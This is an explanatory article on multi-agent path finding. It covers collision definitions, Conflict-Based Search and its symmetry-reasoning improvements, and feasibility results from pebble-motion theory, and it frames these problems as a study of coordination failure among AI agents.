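# Deadlock and collision in multi-agent path finding, and what they show about coordination failure among AI agents

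## The path-finding problem and why it is used to study coordination

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the problem of finding collision-free paths for several agents that move through a shared space at the same time, each from its own start to its own goal. The agents may be warehouse robots, video game characters, trains, or aircraft-towing vehicles. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have worked on the problem for decades, mainly because warehouses and games need solutions.

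The problem also isolates coordination failure, which is hard to see elsewhere. A coordination failure is a bad joint result among agents whose goals are compatible and for whom a better joint plan exists. In path finding, no agent gains from another's failure, but agents can still collide, block one another permanently, or move back and forth without reaching their destinations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls this miscoordination and treats it as one of three basic ways in which groups of AI agents can go wrong, alongside conflict and collusion.

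### The classical problem

The definition usually cited is from *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* by Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), who wrote it down because researchers had been making different assumptions, some of them unstated. The space is a graph, a set of points (vertices) with edges between some of them. On a grid map, every free cell is a vertex and edges join neighbouring cells. Each agent has one start and one goal, and no two agents share a start or a goal. Time runs in whole steps, and every action takes exactly one step. In each step, all agents act at once, and each either waits or moves along an edge to a neighbouring cell. The planner knows the whole map and the position of every agent at all times, an assumption that Zahrádka, Kulich and colleagues (2026) spell out in their survey *42+ Flavors of Multi-Agent Path Finding*.

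A plan for one agent is a sequence of waits and moves that takes it from its start to its goal. A solution is a set of plans, one per agent, that do not conflict. Nearly all of the literature forbids vertex conflicts, in which two agents occupy the same cell at the same time step, and swap conflicts, in which two agents cross the same edge in opposite directions in the same step. An agent that has arrived normally stays in its goal cell, so agents still moving have to go around it.

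It is often easier to consider all the agents at once. A configuration is the positions of all agents at one moment, which Arita and Okumura (2026), in *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF*, write as a tuple with one entry per agent. A solution is then a sequence of configurations that starts with every agent at its start and ends with every agent at its goal, with a legal joint move connecting each configuration to the next.

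Some solutions are better than others, and two measures dominate. Let Tᵢ be the time step at which agent i reaches its goal and stays there. Then

- makespan = max Tᵢ, the time at which the last agent is home;
- flowtime = Σ Tᵢ, the sum of all arrival times, also called the sum of costs.

If an agent reaches its goal, leaves to let another agent through and then comes back, all the time until its final return is counted. Zahrádka and colleagues point out that an agent that is not the last to arrive can wander about without increasing the makespan. Flowtime, however, increases with every time step that any agent is still on its way, so it more closely approximates the use of fuel or battery charge.

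### A junction with four cells

In a small example, a centre cell b has edges to three other cells, a, c and d. Agent 1 starts in a and has to reach c, while agent 2 starts in c and has to reach a. Either agent alone could get there in two steps through b, but if both try this, they collide in b at step 1. If agent 2 waits in c while agent 1 moves into b, each agent then needs the cell the other occupies. One agent must move into d to let the other pass.

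| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | b | d | b | c |
| Agent 2 | c | c | b | a | a |

In the first step, agent 1 enters b while agent 2 waits. In the second, agent 1 moves aside into d and agent 2 enters b behind it. In the third, agent 2 reaches its goal, a, and agent 1 returns to b. In the fourth, agent 1 reaches c. The makespan is 4 and the flowtime is 4 + 3 = 7.

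No plan does better. The agents have to pass each other, which they can do only when one is in d and the other is in b. The agent that uses d needs at least four moves, so the makespan is at least 4. It reaches d at step 2 at the earliest, so the other agent cannot go through b before step 2 or get home before step 3.

The plan assumes that an agent may enter a cell in the same step in which another leaves it, as most search-based work on MAPF permits. Under the stricter rule that a cell must already be empty, the same manoeuvre takes 6 steps and the flowtime rises to 10. A mirror-image plan, in which agent 2 steps aside into d and agent 1 waits, has the same makespan and flowtime, and having two equally good plans turns out to cause trouble.

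### From sliding puzzles to warehouses

The oldest ancestor of the problem is the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four board with one empty square. Mathematicians replaced the board with an arbitrary graph and the tiles with numbered pebbles. In *Coordinating Pebble Motion on Graphs, The Diameter of Permutation Groups, and Applications*, Kornhauser (1984) came to this version through memory management in fully distributed computer systems. Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis gave a polynomial-time method for deciding whether one arrangement of pebbles can be turned into another and for finding the moves. Much of the AI community missed the result, and nearly three decades later Röger and Helmert (2012) pointed out in *Non-optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding is Solved (Since 1984)* that papers at major conferences still listed the problem as open.

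An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n³ for an input of size n. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

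Finding some solution to a path-finding problem is on the easy side of that line, and finding the best one is on the hard side. Goldreich proved in July 1984, in *Finding the Shortest Move-Sequence in the Graph-Generalized 15-Puzzle is NP-Hard*, that finding the best solution is hard for pebbles, and later authors proved the same for MAPF. The number of joint moves gives a sense of why. One agent on a grid has five options, which are to move in one of four directions or wait. In an example from *Search-Based Optimal Solvers for the Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problem* (Felner, Stern and colleagues, 2017), twenty agents have 5²⁰ joint options in a single step, about 95 trillion, though some of those end in collisions. The junction has only twelve possible configurations. In practice, according to Combrink, Roselli and Fabian (2026) in *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding*, optimal methods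 can handle up to the low hundreds of agents, while methods that accept a less than optimal plan can handle thousands.

Video games brought the problem into AI in roughly its present form. *Cooperative Pathfinding* (Silver, 2005) looked for ways to route units in real-time strategy games to separate destinations without collisions. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) described a warehouse system made by the company Kiva, in which low robots drive under shelving units, lift them and carry them to a worker who picks out the goods. The first permanent installation opened in the summer of 2006, and a large distribution centre might need 500 robots or more. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012. By October 2026 it had over a million robots, most of them for moving things around, according to an interview with its robotics vice-president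 relayed by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Researchers are still studying routing at this scale. *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (Khan, 2026) approaches it through optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a mass from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible.

### Who plans, and for how long

In central planning, a single decision-maker sees everything and assigns each agent its path. The table above is a central plan in which the planner has agent 1 step aside. Central planners can often guarantee good or even optimal paths, but they need more computing time as the group grows.

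In decentralised planning, each agent decides for itself. In *Where Paths Collide*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write this as aᵢ(t) = δᵢ(Ωᵢ(t)). At time t, agent i picks its action aᵢ by applying its decision rule δᵢ to what it can observe, Ωᵢ, which may be only a small patch of the map. The rule may be a few lines of hand-written code or a learned policy, which is a function trained to choose an agent's next action from what it observes. With learned policies, researchers usually train one and give every agent a copy, as in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026).

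When Silver took up the problem, game developers were using a simple decentralised method. Each unit planned a route to its destination while ignoring all other units except its immediate neighbours, and replanned whenever it was about to collide with another. The units often fell into cycles. Real systems can combine centralised and decentralised methods. In Kiva's software, a central program assigned the jobs, while a separate agent for each robot planned that robot's path.

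The classical problem also ends once every agent has arrived. In the lifelong version, each agent gets a new goal as soon as it reaches the old one, as warehouse robots do. Makespan has no meaning there because there is no last arrival, so researchers usually measure throughput, the average number of goals the group completes per time step. The lifelong version is easier in one way, since the agents never all have to be at their goals at the same moment, and one that has delivered its load can leave and clear the way. But it is also harder to plan for, because nobody knows the later goals in advance. Arita and Okumura deal with this by planning a limited number of steps ahead, carrying out only the first, and planning again.

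### Failing without a conflict of interest

The agents in the junction have no conflict of interest, because agent 1's goal is c, agent 2's goal is a, and both can reach their goals. They are unlike two drivers who want the same parking space. Better communication may help the drivers avoid a collision, but one of them will still go without the space.

Hammond and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which pure miscoordination requires that the agents rank all outcomes identically, as members of a team do when they can only win a prize together. Agents at the junction might not meet this standard, because its two best plans treat them differently. The agent that steps aside arrives at step 4 and the other at step 3. If each agent cared only about its own arrival, each would prefer that the other use the side cell, and they would have a small conflict of interest. Classical MAPF removes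 this conflict by scoring the group rather than its individual members. Both plans have a flowtime of 7, so an agent that cares about flowtime has no reason to prefer either.

The agents can still fail if each works out both plans correctly but picks one without telling the other. If each picks the plan in which it steps aside, both enter b at step 1 and collide. If each picks the plan in which it waits, both enter b at step 2 and collide. They fail because they haven't agreed on which of the two good plans to carry out, even though neither has misread the map or acted selfishly.

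Hammond and colleagues produced a failure of this kind with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, where cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. Both models were trying to let the ambulance through, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Base models without this training failed in 2. The experimenters chose the clashing conventions deliberately and the models are old, so the failure rate doesn't show how often such clashes would happen on a real road.

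The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, treats miscoordination as a true failure that can be fixed technically, through shared standards and better error handling, whereas conflict and collusion follow from the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but warn that the same abilities may make conflict worse. Some path-finding research also deals with conflict. In *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study self-interested agents that may lie to the planner about their goals, and design rules under which they gain nothing by lying. In the classical problem, agents have no reason to lie, so failures cannot come from bad motives.

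A second advantage is that anyone can check a joint plan by comparing each pair of agents' positions and moves at every time step. With k agents there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the junction has one pair and four steps to check. The check also gives a definite meaning to the claim that a better joint plan exists. If two agents jam in the junction, the table proves that they could have avoided it. Without cell d, the junction is a plain corridor and no plan lets the agents pass, so getting stuck there is not a coordination failure.

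This clarity depends on assumptions that Zahrádka and colleagues sort into five groups. Each agent has exactly one goal, a single cell that it may enter whenever the cell is free. All information is available before anyone moves. Every action succeeds, and the agents stay perfectly synchronized. Space and time are discrete, and every cell is as good as any other. Finally, an agent fills one cell and can set off in any direction without having to turn, accelerate or brake. Most of the 48 variants of the problem in their survey drop or change one or more of these assumptions.

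Some of the assumptions can be expressed as measurements for physical robots. Combrink and colleagues calculate that for round robots on a square grid, the classical rules guarantee no collisions only if the robot's radius is at most √2/4, or about 0.35, of the distance between neighbouring cells. The assumption that matters most for coordination, that the agents share one objective for the group, can't be expressed this way. *SOCIALMAPF* (2022) says this assumption separates the classical problem from that of people walking towards each other in a narrow hallway, each with private reasons to hurry.

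## Collisions and how they multiply

Finding a collision-free plan requires a definition of collision, and researchers don't all use the same one. Stern and colleagues collected five kinds of conflict from the literature. They write πᵢ[x] for the cell agent i is in after the first x steps of its plan. Two plans have a given kind of conflict if its condition in the table holds at some step x.

| Conflict | Condition | What happens |
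|---|---|---|
| Vertex | πᵢ[x] = πⱼ[x] | Both agents are in one cell |
| Edge | πᵢ[x] = πⱼ[x] and πᵢ[x+1] = πⱼ[x+1] | Both cross one edge together, in the same direction |
| Swap | πᵢ[x+1] = πⱼ[x] and πⱼ[x+1] = πᵢ[x] | The agents exchange cells |
| Following | πᵢ[x+1] = πⱼ[x] | Agent i enters the cell where agent j was one step earlier |
| Cycle | π₁[x+1] = π₂[x], π₂[x+1] = π₃[x], …, πₘ[x+1] = π₁[x] | A ring of m agents rotates, each entering the next one's cell |

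The names are a trap, because many papers say "edge conflict" when they mean a swap.

Banning one kind of conflict can rule out others. Two agents that cross an edge side by side share a cell before and after, so a ban on vertex conflicts also rules out edge conflicts. A swap is a cycle of two agents, and every cycle is made of following moves, so a ban on following also rules out cycles and swaps. Banning vertex and following conflicts therefore rules out all five kinds.

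Most papers forbid only vertex and swap conflicts. As Zahrádka and colleagues explain, agents that follow one another or rotate in a ring never touch. Each cell is free by the time the next agent arrives, and a column of robots can set off together. Following is still banned mainly in the pebble version of the problem, where a pebble needs an empty point to move into. A few papers allow even swaps, because they study robots that can hand parcels to each other, and exchanging parcels with a neighbour has the same effect as changing places.

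### Why a swap needs its own ban

Suppose agent 1 in cell u and agent 2 in the neighbouring cell v swap places in one time step. A check for vertex conflicts misses this, because neither cell holds two agents at any time step and the model has no positions between steps. On a real floor, the two robots would collide head-on halfway.

In the junction, a planner that checked only for vertex conflicts would send agent 1 along a, b, c and have agent 2 wait one step before following c, b, a. At step 1, agent 1 is in b and agent 2 is in c, and at step 2 they swap cells. This plan has a makespan of 3 and a flowtime of 5, and it never uses the side cell d. It would also pass the planner's check in the plain corridor, where no valid plan exists.

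### Following when a robot is late

The four-step plan for the junction contains two following moves. Agent 2 enters b as agent 1 leaves it, and one step later agent 1 moves back into b as agent 2 leaves. Both moves depend on the agent in front leaving on time. If agent 1's wheels slip and it stays in b, agent 2 drives into it.

Real robots are often late. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) lists mechanical problems, errors in a robot's estimate of its own position, and people walking through the area as causes. A rotating ring is even more vulnerable to delays than a single following move, because every agent in it depends on the one ahead. If each agent waits for the cell ahead to empty, none can start and the ring deadlocks.

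A ban on following is the stricter rule under which the junction takes 6 steps. The plan then looks like this:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | b | d | d | d | b | c |
| Agent 2 | c | c | c | b | a | a | a |

Agent 1 reaches d at step 2 as before, but agent 2 can't enter b until step 3, when b has already been empty for a step. Agent 1 then has to wait in d until agent 2 has left b. The map and the goals are the same as before, and only the definition of a collision has changed:

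| Forbidden conflicts | Makespan | Flowtime |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex only | 3 | 5 |
| Vertex and swap | 4 | 7 |
| Vertex and following | 6 | 10 |

The extra time gives some protection against delays. In the stricter plan, no agent enters a cell until at least one full step after the last occupant was due to leave, so the plan stays collision-free if one or both agents fall one step behind. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding and Executing* generalises this to k-robust plans, which agents can still carry out after up to k delays.

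If a robot may be late by any amount, no fixed margin is enough. Ma, Kumar and Koenig (2016), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities*, studied robots whose every move fails with some probability p, so that a move takes 1/(1 − p) steps on average. Their plans forbid following, and the agents don't rely on the clock to carry them out. Instead, each agent keeps to the planned order of visits to each cell, and enters a cell only after receiving messages that the agents due there earlier have left. In the junction, agent 2 would stay in c until agent 1 reported that it was out of b, however long that took. Ma and colleagues prove that this scheme prevents collisions. It needs reliable messages, which the classical model leaves out because its agents can't be late.

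### Conflict-Based Search

Once the definition is fixed, a planner has to find a set of paths with no conflicts. The obvious method is to search through configurations with A\*, a standard algorithm that always extends the partial route with the lowest estimated total cost. With many agents, there are far too many configurations for this. Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*, described an alternative that only ever plans for one agent at a time. Conflict-Based Search (CBS) has since become the basis of many other path-finding algorithms. It works as follows:

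1. Find a shortest path for each agent as if the others did not exist. These paths are the root of a tree, and their total length is the root's cost.
2. Take the cheapest node that is still open and go through its paths step by step. If they have no conflict, stop and return them.
3. If agents i and j are both in cell v at step t, create two child nodes. One forbids agent i to be in v at step t, and the other forbids agent j. For a swap, each child instead forbids one of the agents to make its move along that edge in that step.
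4. In each child, find a new shortest path for the newly constrained agent only, subject to all its constraints so far. If it has no such path, discard the child. Then return to step 2.

When several paths are equally short, the algorithm takes the one that conflicts least with the other agents' paths. It also breaks ties between nodes by taking the one with the fewest conflicts.

In the junction, each agent's shortest path goes straight through b, so the root has a cost of 4 and a vertex conflict in b at time step 1. The table follows the branch in which agent 1 has to give way first. Each node also inherits the constraints of the nodes above it, so node 1.2.2 has three. The "second step" is the move between time steps 1 and 2.

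| Node | New constraint | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Cost | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | a b c | c b a | 4 | both in b at step 1 |
| 1 | agent 1 not in b at step 1 | a a b c | c b a | 5 | swap of a and b in the second step |
| 1.1 | agent 1 not from a to b in the second step | a a a b c | c b a | 6 | both in a at step 2 |
| 1.2 | agent 2 not from b to a in the second step | a a b c | c c b a | 6 | both in b at step 2 |
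| 1.2.1 | agent 1 not in b at step 2 | a a a b c | c c b a | 7 | swap of a and b in the third step |
| 1.2.2 | agent 2 not in b at step 2 | a a b c | c b d b a | 7 | none |

The other branch is the mirror image, and it ends in the plan where agent 1 steps aside. Altogether, the search expands one node of cost 4, two of cost 5 and four of cost 6 before it reaches a solution of cost 7. In all seven nodes, the agents wait somewhere and still collide. The side cell appears only in node 1.2.2, where agent 2 has three shortest paths of length 4. The tie-breaking rule selects the one through d because the other two lead to a swap with agent 1.

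CBS always returns a plan with the lowest possible flowtime if any valid plan exists. If none exists, the basic algorithm can run forever. Sharon and colleagues' proof has three parts. First, a node's flowtime is never higher than that of any valid solution that obeys its constraints, because the node gives each agent its shortest permitted path and ignores collisions. Second, splitting a node never rules out a valid solution. A solution could break both new constraints only if both agents were in v at step t, and then it wouldn't be valid. So every valid solution still obeys the constraints of at least one open node. Third, the algorithm always takes the open node with the lowest flowtime. When that node has no conflicts, every other valid solution obeys the constraints of an open node whose flowtime is at least as high, so none can have a lower flowtime.

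How well conflict-based search (CBS) works depends on the shape of the map. Felner and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, two agents must pass through one shared cell, and each can choose among m cells on the way there. A\* tries every combination of those choices and expands m² + 3 joint states. CBS expands only 2m + 14 single-agent states, because it has to resolve just one collision, in the shared cell, by making one agent wait. With m = 10, A\* expands 103 states and CBS expands 34. In the second case, the agents cross a small open area, and A\* needs 8 states while CBS needs 54. It seems odd that CBS finds open space harder than a bottleneck, since the agents have more room to avoid each other.

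### One encounter, many conflicts

Li, Harabor and colleagues (2021), in *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search*, attribute this to what they call pairwise symmetry, where two agents have many paths that look equally good but every combination of them collides. The symmetry is between paths, not between identical agents. When CBS bars an agent from one cell at one time step, the agent switches to an equivalent path, and the same encounter comes back as a new conflict. They identify three common forms of this symmetry.

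Two agents whose routes cross in a rectangular area can collide on every pair of shortest paths. For example, on a four-by-four grid with columns A to D and rows 1 to 4, agent 1 goes from A2 to D3 and agent 2 goes from B1 to C4. Each has four shortest paths of four steps, which differ only in when agent 1 makes its one step down or agent 2 makes its one step across. The routes cross in the square formed by B2, C2, B3 and C3. Both agents start the same distance from each of those cells, so if they use the same cell, they reach it at the same time. All sixteen pairs of shortest paths collide. One agent can avoid the collision by waiting a step, which raises the combined total from 8 time steps to 9. To prove that 8 is impossible, conflict-based search (CBS) builds a tree with five nodes whose plans total 8 steps and all contain a collision. The number of such nodes grows exponentially with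 the size of the crossing area.

Li and colleagues replace the single-cell constraint with a barrier along the side where an agent would leave the square. One child bars agent 1 from C2 at step 2 and from C3 at step 3, and the other bars agent 2 from B3 at step 2 and from C3 at step 3. Each barrier blocks all four of that agent's shortest paths, so one split resolves the conflict. The split loses no solutions, because if both agents passed through their barriers, one would cross the square from left to right and the other from top to bottom, and they would collide.

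**Corridors.** Suppose cells A3, B3, C3 and D3 form a passage one cell wide. Agent 1 enters at A3 on its way from A4 to D4, and agent 2 enters at D3 on its way from D2 to A2. On their shortest paths they swap B3 and C3 in the third step. If one of them waits a step, the collision only moves along the passage, as it did in the junction when agent 1 waited in a. One agent has to wait outside for four steps, until the other is through. CBS reaches this solution by adding one step of waiting at a time, and at each step it branches on which agent waits. In a corridor of length k, counted in moves from end to end, it expands about 2^(k+1) nodes, which is 16 for this corridor (k = 3) and over two million for k = 20.

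The remedy is to forbid a whole range of times. Agent 1 can get through the corridor to D3 at step 4 at the earliest. If it goes first, agent 2 can enter D3 at step 5 and come out at A3 at step 8. So one child forbids agent 2 from being in A3 from step 0 to step 7, and the other forbids agent 1 from being in D3 during the same period. The constrained agent waits outside for four steps, and one split resolves the conflict.

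**Targets.** The third form arises when an agent has reached its target and blocks another agent's path. Agent 1 travels along a row from A2 to E2, while agent 2 only has to go from C2 to D2. Agent 2 arrives at step 1 and stays, and agent 1 runs into it at step 3. Waiting doesn't help agent 1, because agent 2 will still be there. In the best plan, agent 2 moves to C3, lets agent 1 pass and then goes to D2, which adds 3 to the total cost. Each step agent 1 waits adds only 1, so CBS tries the lower-cost waiting plans first, even though they can't work.

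Li and colleagues instead split on when agent 2 arrives. In one child, agent 2 finishes after step 3. In the other, it finishes by step 3, and no other agent can use D2 from then on. Agent 1 has no other way to reach E2, so the algorithm discards the second child immediately.

A single target conflict takes CBS little work to resolve. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the number of expanded nodes rose in line with the distance agent 1 had to travel, from 10 nodes at a distance of 10 to 50 at a distance of 50. But when they put two copies of the conflict in one instance, with four agents, the counts at the same distances were 50 and 750. Although the two pairs didn't interact, CBS had to combine every unfinished way of resolving the first conflict with the ways of resolving the second. With more pairs, the number of expanded nodes grows exponentially with the number of agents.

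Li and colleagues ran 1,200 instances on eight benchmark maps, with a one-minute limit for each. They compared an already improved version of CBS with the same program plus all three remedies. The version without the remedies solved 472 instances, and the version with them solved 887. Only three instances were solved by the

version without the remedies alone. The next table gives the largest number of agents for which each version solved every test instance.

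| Map | Without the remedies | With them |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3 | 89 |
| Game map with large open areas | 5 | 67 |
| Warehouse | 17 | 84 |
| Empty grid | 18 | 82 |
| Grid with random obstacles | 35 | 47 |
| Maze | 2 | 2 |

The gains are largest on open maps, and on several of them the three remedies together helped far more than any one did alone. An instance usually contains more than one kind of symmetry, and leaving just one kind untreated is enough to use up the one-minute time limit. On the warehouse map, about 56 percent of all splits dealt with target conflicts, 10 percent with corridors and 5 percent with rectangles. The target figure is somewhat inflated because the program handles target conflicts first when several kinds are present.

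These results suggest that much of the difficulty on such maps came from CBS describing collisions one cell and one moment at a time, rather than from the collisions themselves. But this doesn't explain all of the difficulty. Neither version solved the remaining 310 instances within the minute, and Li and colleagues note that crowded maps produce entanglements of three or more agents, which reasoning about pairs doesn't cover. Finding the best plan is also NP-hard whatever constraints the algorithm uses.

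### Local collisions, global costs

A vertex or swap conflict involves two agents at one place and one moment, so comparing plans in pairs is enough to find it. Resolving it can involve other agents, because the agent that gives way has to go somewhere else or arrive later, and others may plan to be there at that time.

Sharon and colleagues encountered this problem in groups of agents that repeatedly conflicted. They added an option to CBS that counts the conflicts between each pair of agents and, once the count passes a chosen limit, merges the two into one composite agent and plans for them jointly. This loses some of the advantage of planning for one agent at a time, but on their test maps the combination outperformed both plain CBS and the rival methods.

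*Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) studies how to repair a plan after one agent has fallen behind. Every agent keeps its route, and the repair only delays agents that might run into the late one. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (2025) cites a proof that computing the smallest number of added delays is APX-hard. This means that, unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to that minimum.

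Adding one agent to the junction shows the gap. Agent 3 starts in cell d, which is also its goal, so it plans to stay there. Its plan conflicts with neither of the two shortest paths through b, and the only conflict at the root of the tree is still the one between agents 1 and 2 in b at step 1. Any two of the three agents have a solution without the third, but all three together have none. Whichever agent enters b, the other two side cells are occupied, and an occupant could get out only through b, which would be a swap, so the agent in b can only go back to where it came from.

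## When a solution exists at all

An instance of the path-finding problem is feasible if it has at least one collision-free solution. The junction with a third agent parked in d is infeasible, so agents that get stuck there haven't failed to coordinate. We can call a jam a coordination failure only if we know the instance was feasible. A planner's failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists, because the planner may have missed one, and basic CBS can run forever on an infeasible instance. Feasibility therefore needs a separate test, and mathematicians found a fast one in 1984 for maps whose edges run both ways.

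### Two agents on a line

Suppose cell d is removed from the junction and the remaining cells a, b and c are numbered 1, 2 and 3. Let x₁ and x₂ be the agents' positions and g = x₂ − x₁ the gap between them. The gap starts at 2 and must end at −2. Each agent moves at most one cell per step, so g changes by at most 2 per step. To go from positive to negative, g must either equal 0 at some step or jump from 1 to −1. If g is 0, both agents are in the same cell, which is a vertex conflict. If g jumps from 1 to −1, two neighbouring agents have exchanged cells, which is a swap conflict. The rules forbid both, so g stays positive and the agents never pass each other.

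The proof holds for a line of any length. Two robots in a thousand-cell corridor are as stuck as two in a three-cell corridor, even though the longer one has 998 empty cells.

With d restored, the cells no longer lie in a single line, and the argument fails at b. Two agents can now get from any of the junction's twelve configurations to any other. Three agents have 24 possible configurations on the four cells, but from any one of them they can reach only three others.

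### One empty cell and the 15-puzzle

If agents can move only into empty cells, at least one cell must be empty for any agent to move. In 1974 Wilson settled the case of exactly one empty cell for biconnected maps, which stay connected when any single cell is removed. The 15-puzzle board is biconnected, but the junction isn't, because removing b leaves three separate cells.

Parity limits which arrangements of the 15-puzzle a player can reach. Any rearrangement of the tiles can be built from exchanges of two tiles. It is even if the number of exchanges is even and odd if the number is odd, and no rearrangement is both. Each slide exchanges a tile with the empty square and, if the board is coloured like a chessboard, moves the empty square to the other colour. If the empty square starts and finishes in the same corner, the player has therefore made an even number of slides, so the rearrangement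 of the tiles is even. Exchanging only tiles 14 and 15 is an odd rearrangement, so no sequence of slides can achieve it.

Every even rearrangement is possible, though. Moving the empty square once around a two-by-two block cycles the block's three tiles, so that each takes the place of the next. To cycle any other three tiles, the player slides them into the block, cycles them, and then reverses the first slides to put the other tiles back. *Coordinating Pebble Motion on Graphs, The Diameter of Permutation Groups, and Applications* includes a proof that n − 2 of these three-tile cycles are enough for any even rearrangement of n tiles, which makes 13 for this puzzle. With the empty square in a given corner, the player can therefore reach exactly half of the 15! arrangements, or about 654 billion.

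Wilson's theorem extends this to other biconnected maps. If two colours are enough to give neighbouring cells different colours, the agents can reach exactly the even rearrangements. If not, the map contains a loop with an odd number of cells. Moving the empty cell around that loop produces an odd rearrangement, so the agents can reach every arrangement.

The theorem has two exceptions. The first is a map that is a single ring, called a polygon in the literature, where agents can only circulate and so keep their cyclic order. The second is a seven-cell map, a hexagon with a seventh cell joined to two opposite corners. An exhaustive calculation shows that no sequence of moves on this map rotates three agents among their positions and leaves the others in place, even though the map contains loops of five cells and the general rule would therefore allow any rearrangement. Kornhauser suggests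 handling this map with a lookup table.

### Two or more empty cells

In 1984, Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis extended the theory to every map and any number of agents. The parity condition disappears once at least two cells are empty, because two agents can then trade places at a cell with three neighbours, as they do in the junction. Whether a solution exists then depends on the number of empty cells relative to the length of the corridors.

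*Structural Origins of Cubic Complexity in Pebble Motion* (Nakamigawa and Sakuma, 2025) gives the modern statement of the condition. If a map is connected, isn't a ring, and has q empty cells, with q at least 2, the agents can get from every configuration to every other exactly when the map has no isthmus of q cells. An isthmus is a single-file stretch of cells, including any junction cells at its ends, in which the loss of any one cell or edge would cut the map in two.

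The line is a special case. With n cells and two agents, n − 2 cells are empty, and the n − 2 inner cells form an isthmus of the same length. Each added cell increases both numbers by one, so a longer corridor never helps.

A map of six cells illustrates the condition. Two adjacent junction cells, u on the left and v on the right, form an isthmus of two cells, and each has two dead-end side cells. When four agents occupy the side cells, only two cells are empty, so the condition fails. The two agents on the left can still swap places. The first moves through u into v, the second moves through u into the first agent's old side cell, and the first then returns to the second agent's old side cell. However, neither can settle on the right, because an agent at v has two occupied dead ends in front of it and all the empty cells behind it. If one of the right-hand agents is removed, three cells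 are empty and the remaining three agents can reach every configuration.

An instance can be feasible even when the condition fails, for example when only the two left-hand agents need to trade places. The 1984 procedure covers such instances by cutting the map at the isthmuses that are too long to cross and working out which agents are confined to each part. The instance is feasible if each part has the same agents at the start and at the goal, and any agents trapped in the corridors between parts keep their order. With one empty cell, the parts also have to pass Wilson's test. The whole procedure takes polynomial time. *A Linear Time Algorithm for the Feasibility of Pebble Motion on Graphs* (Yu, 2013) gives a faster version, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of cells and edges. A planner can run this test first to avoid searching for a plan that doesn't exist.

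These results are for pebbles, which move one at a time into cells that are already empty. Classical MAPF also lets agents move at the same time. Nebel (2023) states in *The Small Solution Hypothesis for MAPF on Strongly Connected Directed Graphs* that letting agents move in parallel or follow one another in a train shortens plans but doesn't change which instances are feasible. Letting a full ring of agents rotate does change which instances are feasible. For example, three agents that fill a triangle have no empty cell to move into, but under the classical rules they can all rotate together. Yu and Rus (2012) showed in *Pebble Motion on Graphs with Rotations* that one can still decide feasibility in linear time when such rotations are allowed.

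### How long the plans get

The 1984 work also shows that on a map with n cells, every solvable instance has a solution of O(n³) moves, meaning at most some constant times n³, and that some instances need on the order of n³ moves.

Kornhauser proves the second part with a ring of 2i + 1 cells that holds 2i agents and has one spot where two neighbours can trade places. Each agent has a partner, which starts on the opposite side of the ring, i places away, and must end up next to it. The total distance between partners must therefore fall from i² to i. A trade moves two agents by one place each, which lowers the total by at most 2, so the agents need at least (i² − i)/2 trades. Between trades, the whole ring has to turn, which takes about 2i moves. For 100 agents on 101 cells, that is at least 1,225 trades and more than 100,000 moves.

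Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis suspected that few maps require plans this long, and Nakamigawa and Sakuma have largely confirmed it. Nakamigawa and Sakuma prove that plan length can grow with the cube of n, the number of cells, only if the number of empty cells stays below a fixed limit as the map grows. They conjecture that the map must also be essentially one large ring with a few small attachments. On a square grid with only two empty cells, the number of moves grows no faster than n^1.5. Ignoring constant factors, that is a million moves on a grid of 10,000 cells, where n³ would be a trillion. On maps without loops, the bound is n² log n. Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis had given n² for these maps in 1984, but they wrongly assumed that any one agent can always be moved to any cell in a number of moves proportional to n.

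None of this makes the shortest plan easy to find. Goldreich's hardness result concerns the same two-way maps.

### From a forgotten theorem to a working algorithm

Robotics and AI researchers spent years rediscovering pieces of this theory. Röger and Helmert list several algorithms from 2008 to 2011, each with a guarantee for its own class of maps, and note that the thesis already contained many of the underlying ideas. One group had published three conditions under which every arrangement on a loop-free map is solvable, and these were a special case of the 1984 criteria.

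Röger and Helmert suggest two reasons why the method was neglected. The published conference paper is sketchy and keeps referring to a final version that never appeared. The thesis has all the details but doesn't set out the method in one place. Most of the method is given as proofs about permutation groups, and a programmer has to extract the steps from them. As far as Röger and Helmert knew in 2012, nobody had implemented the whole method.

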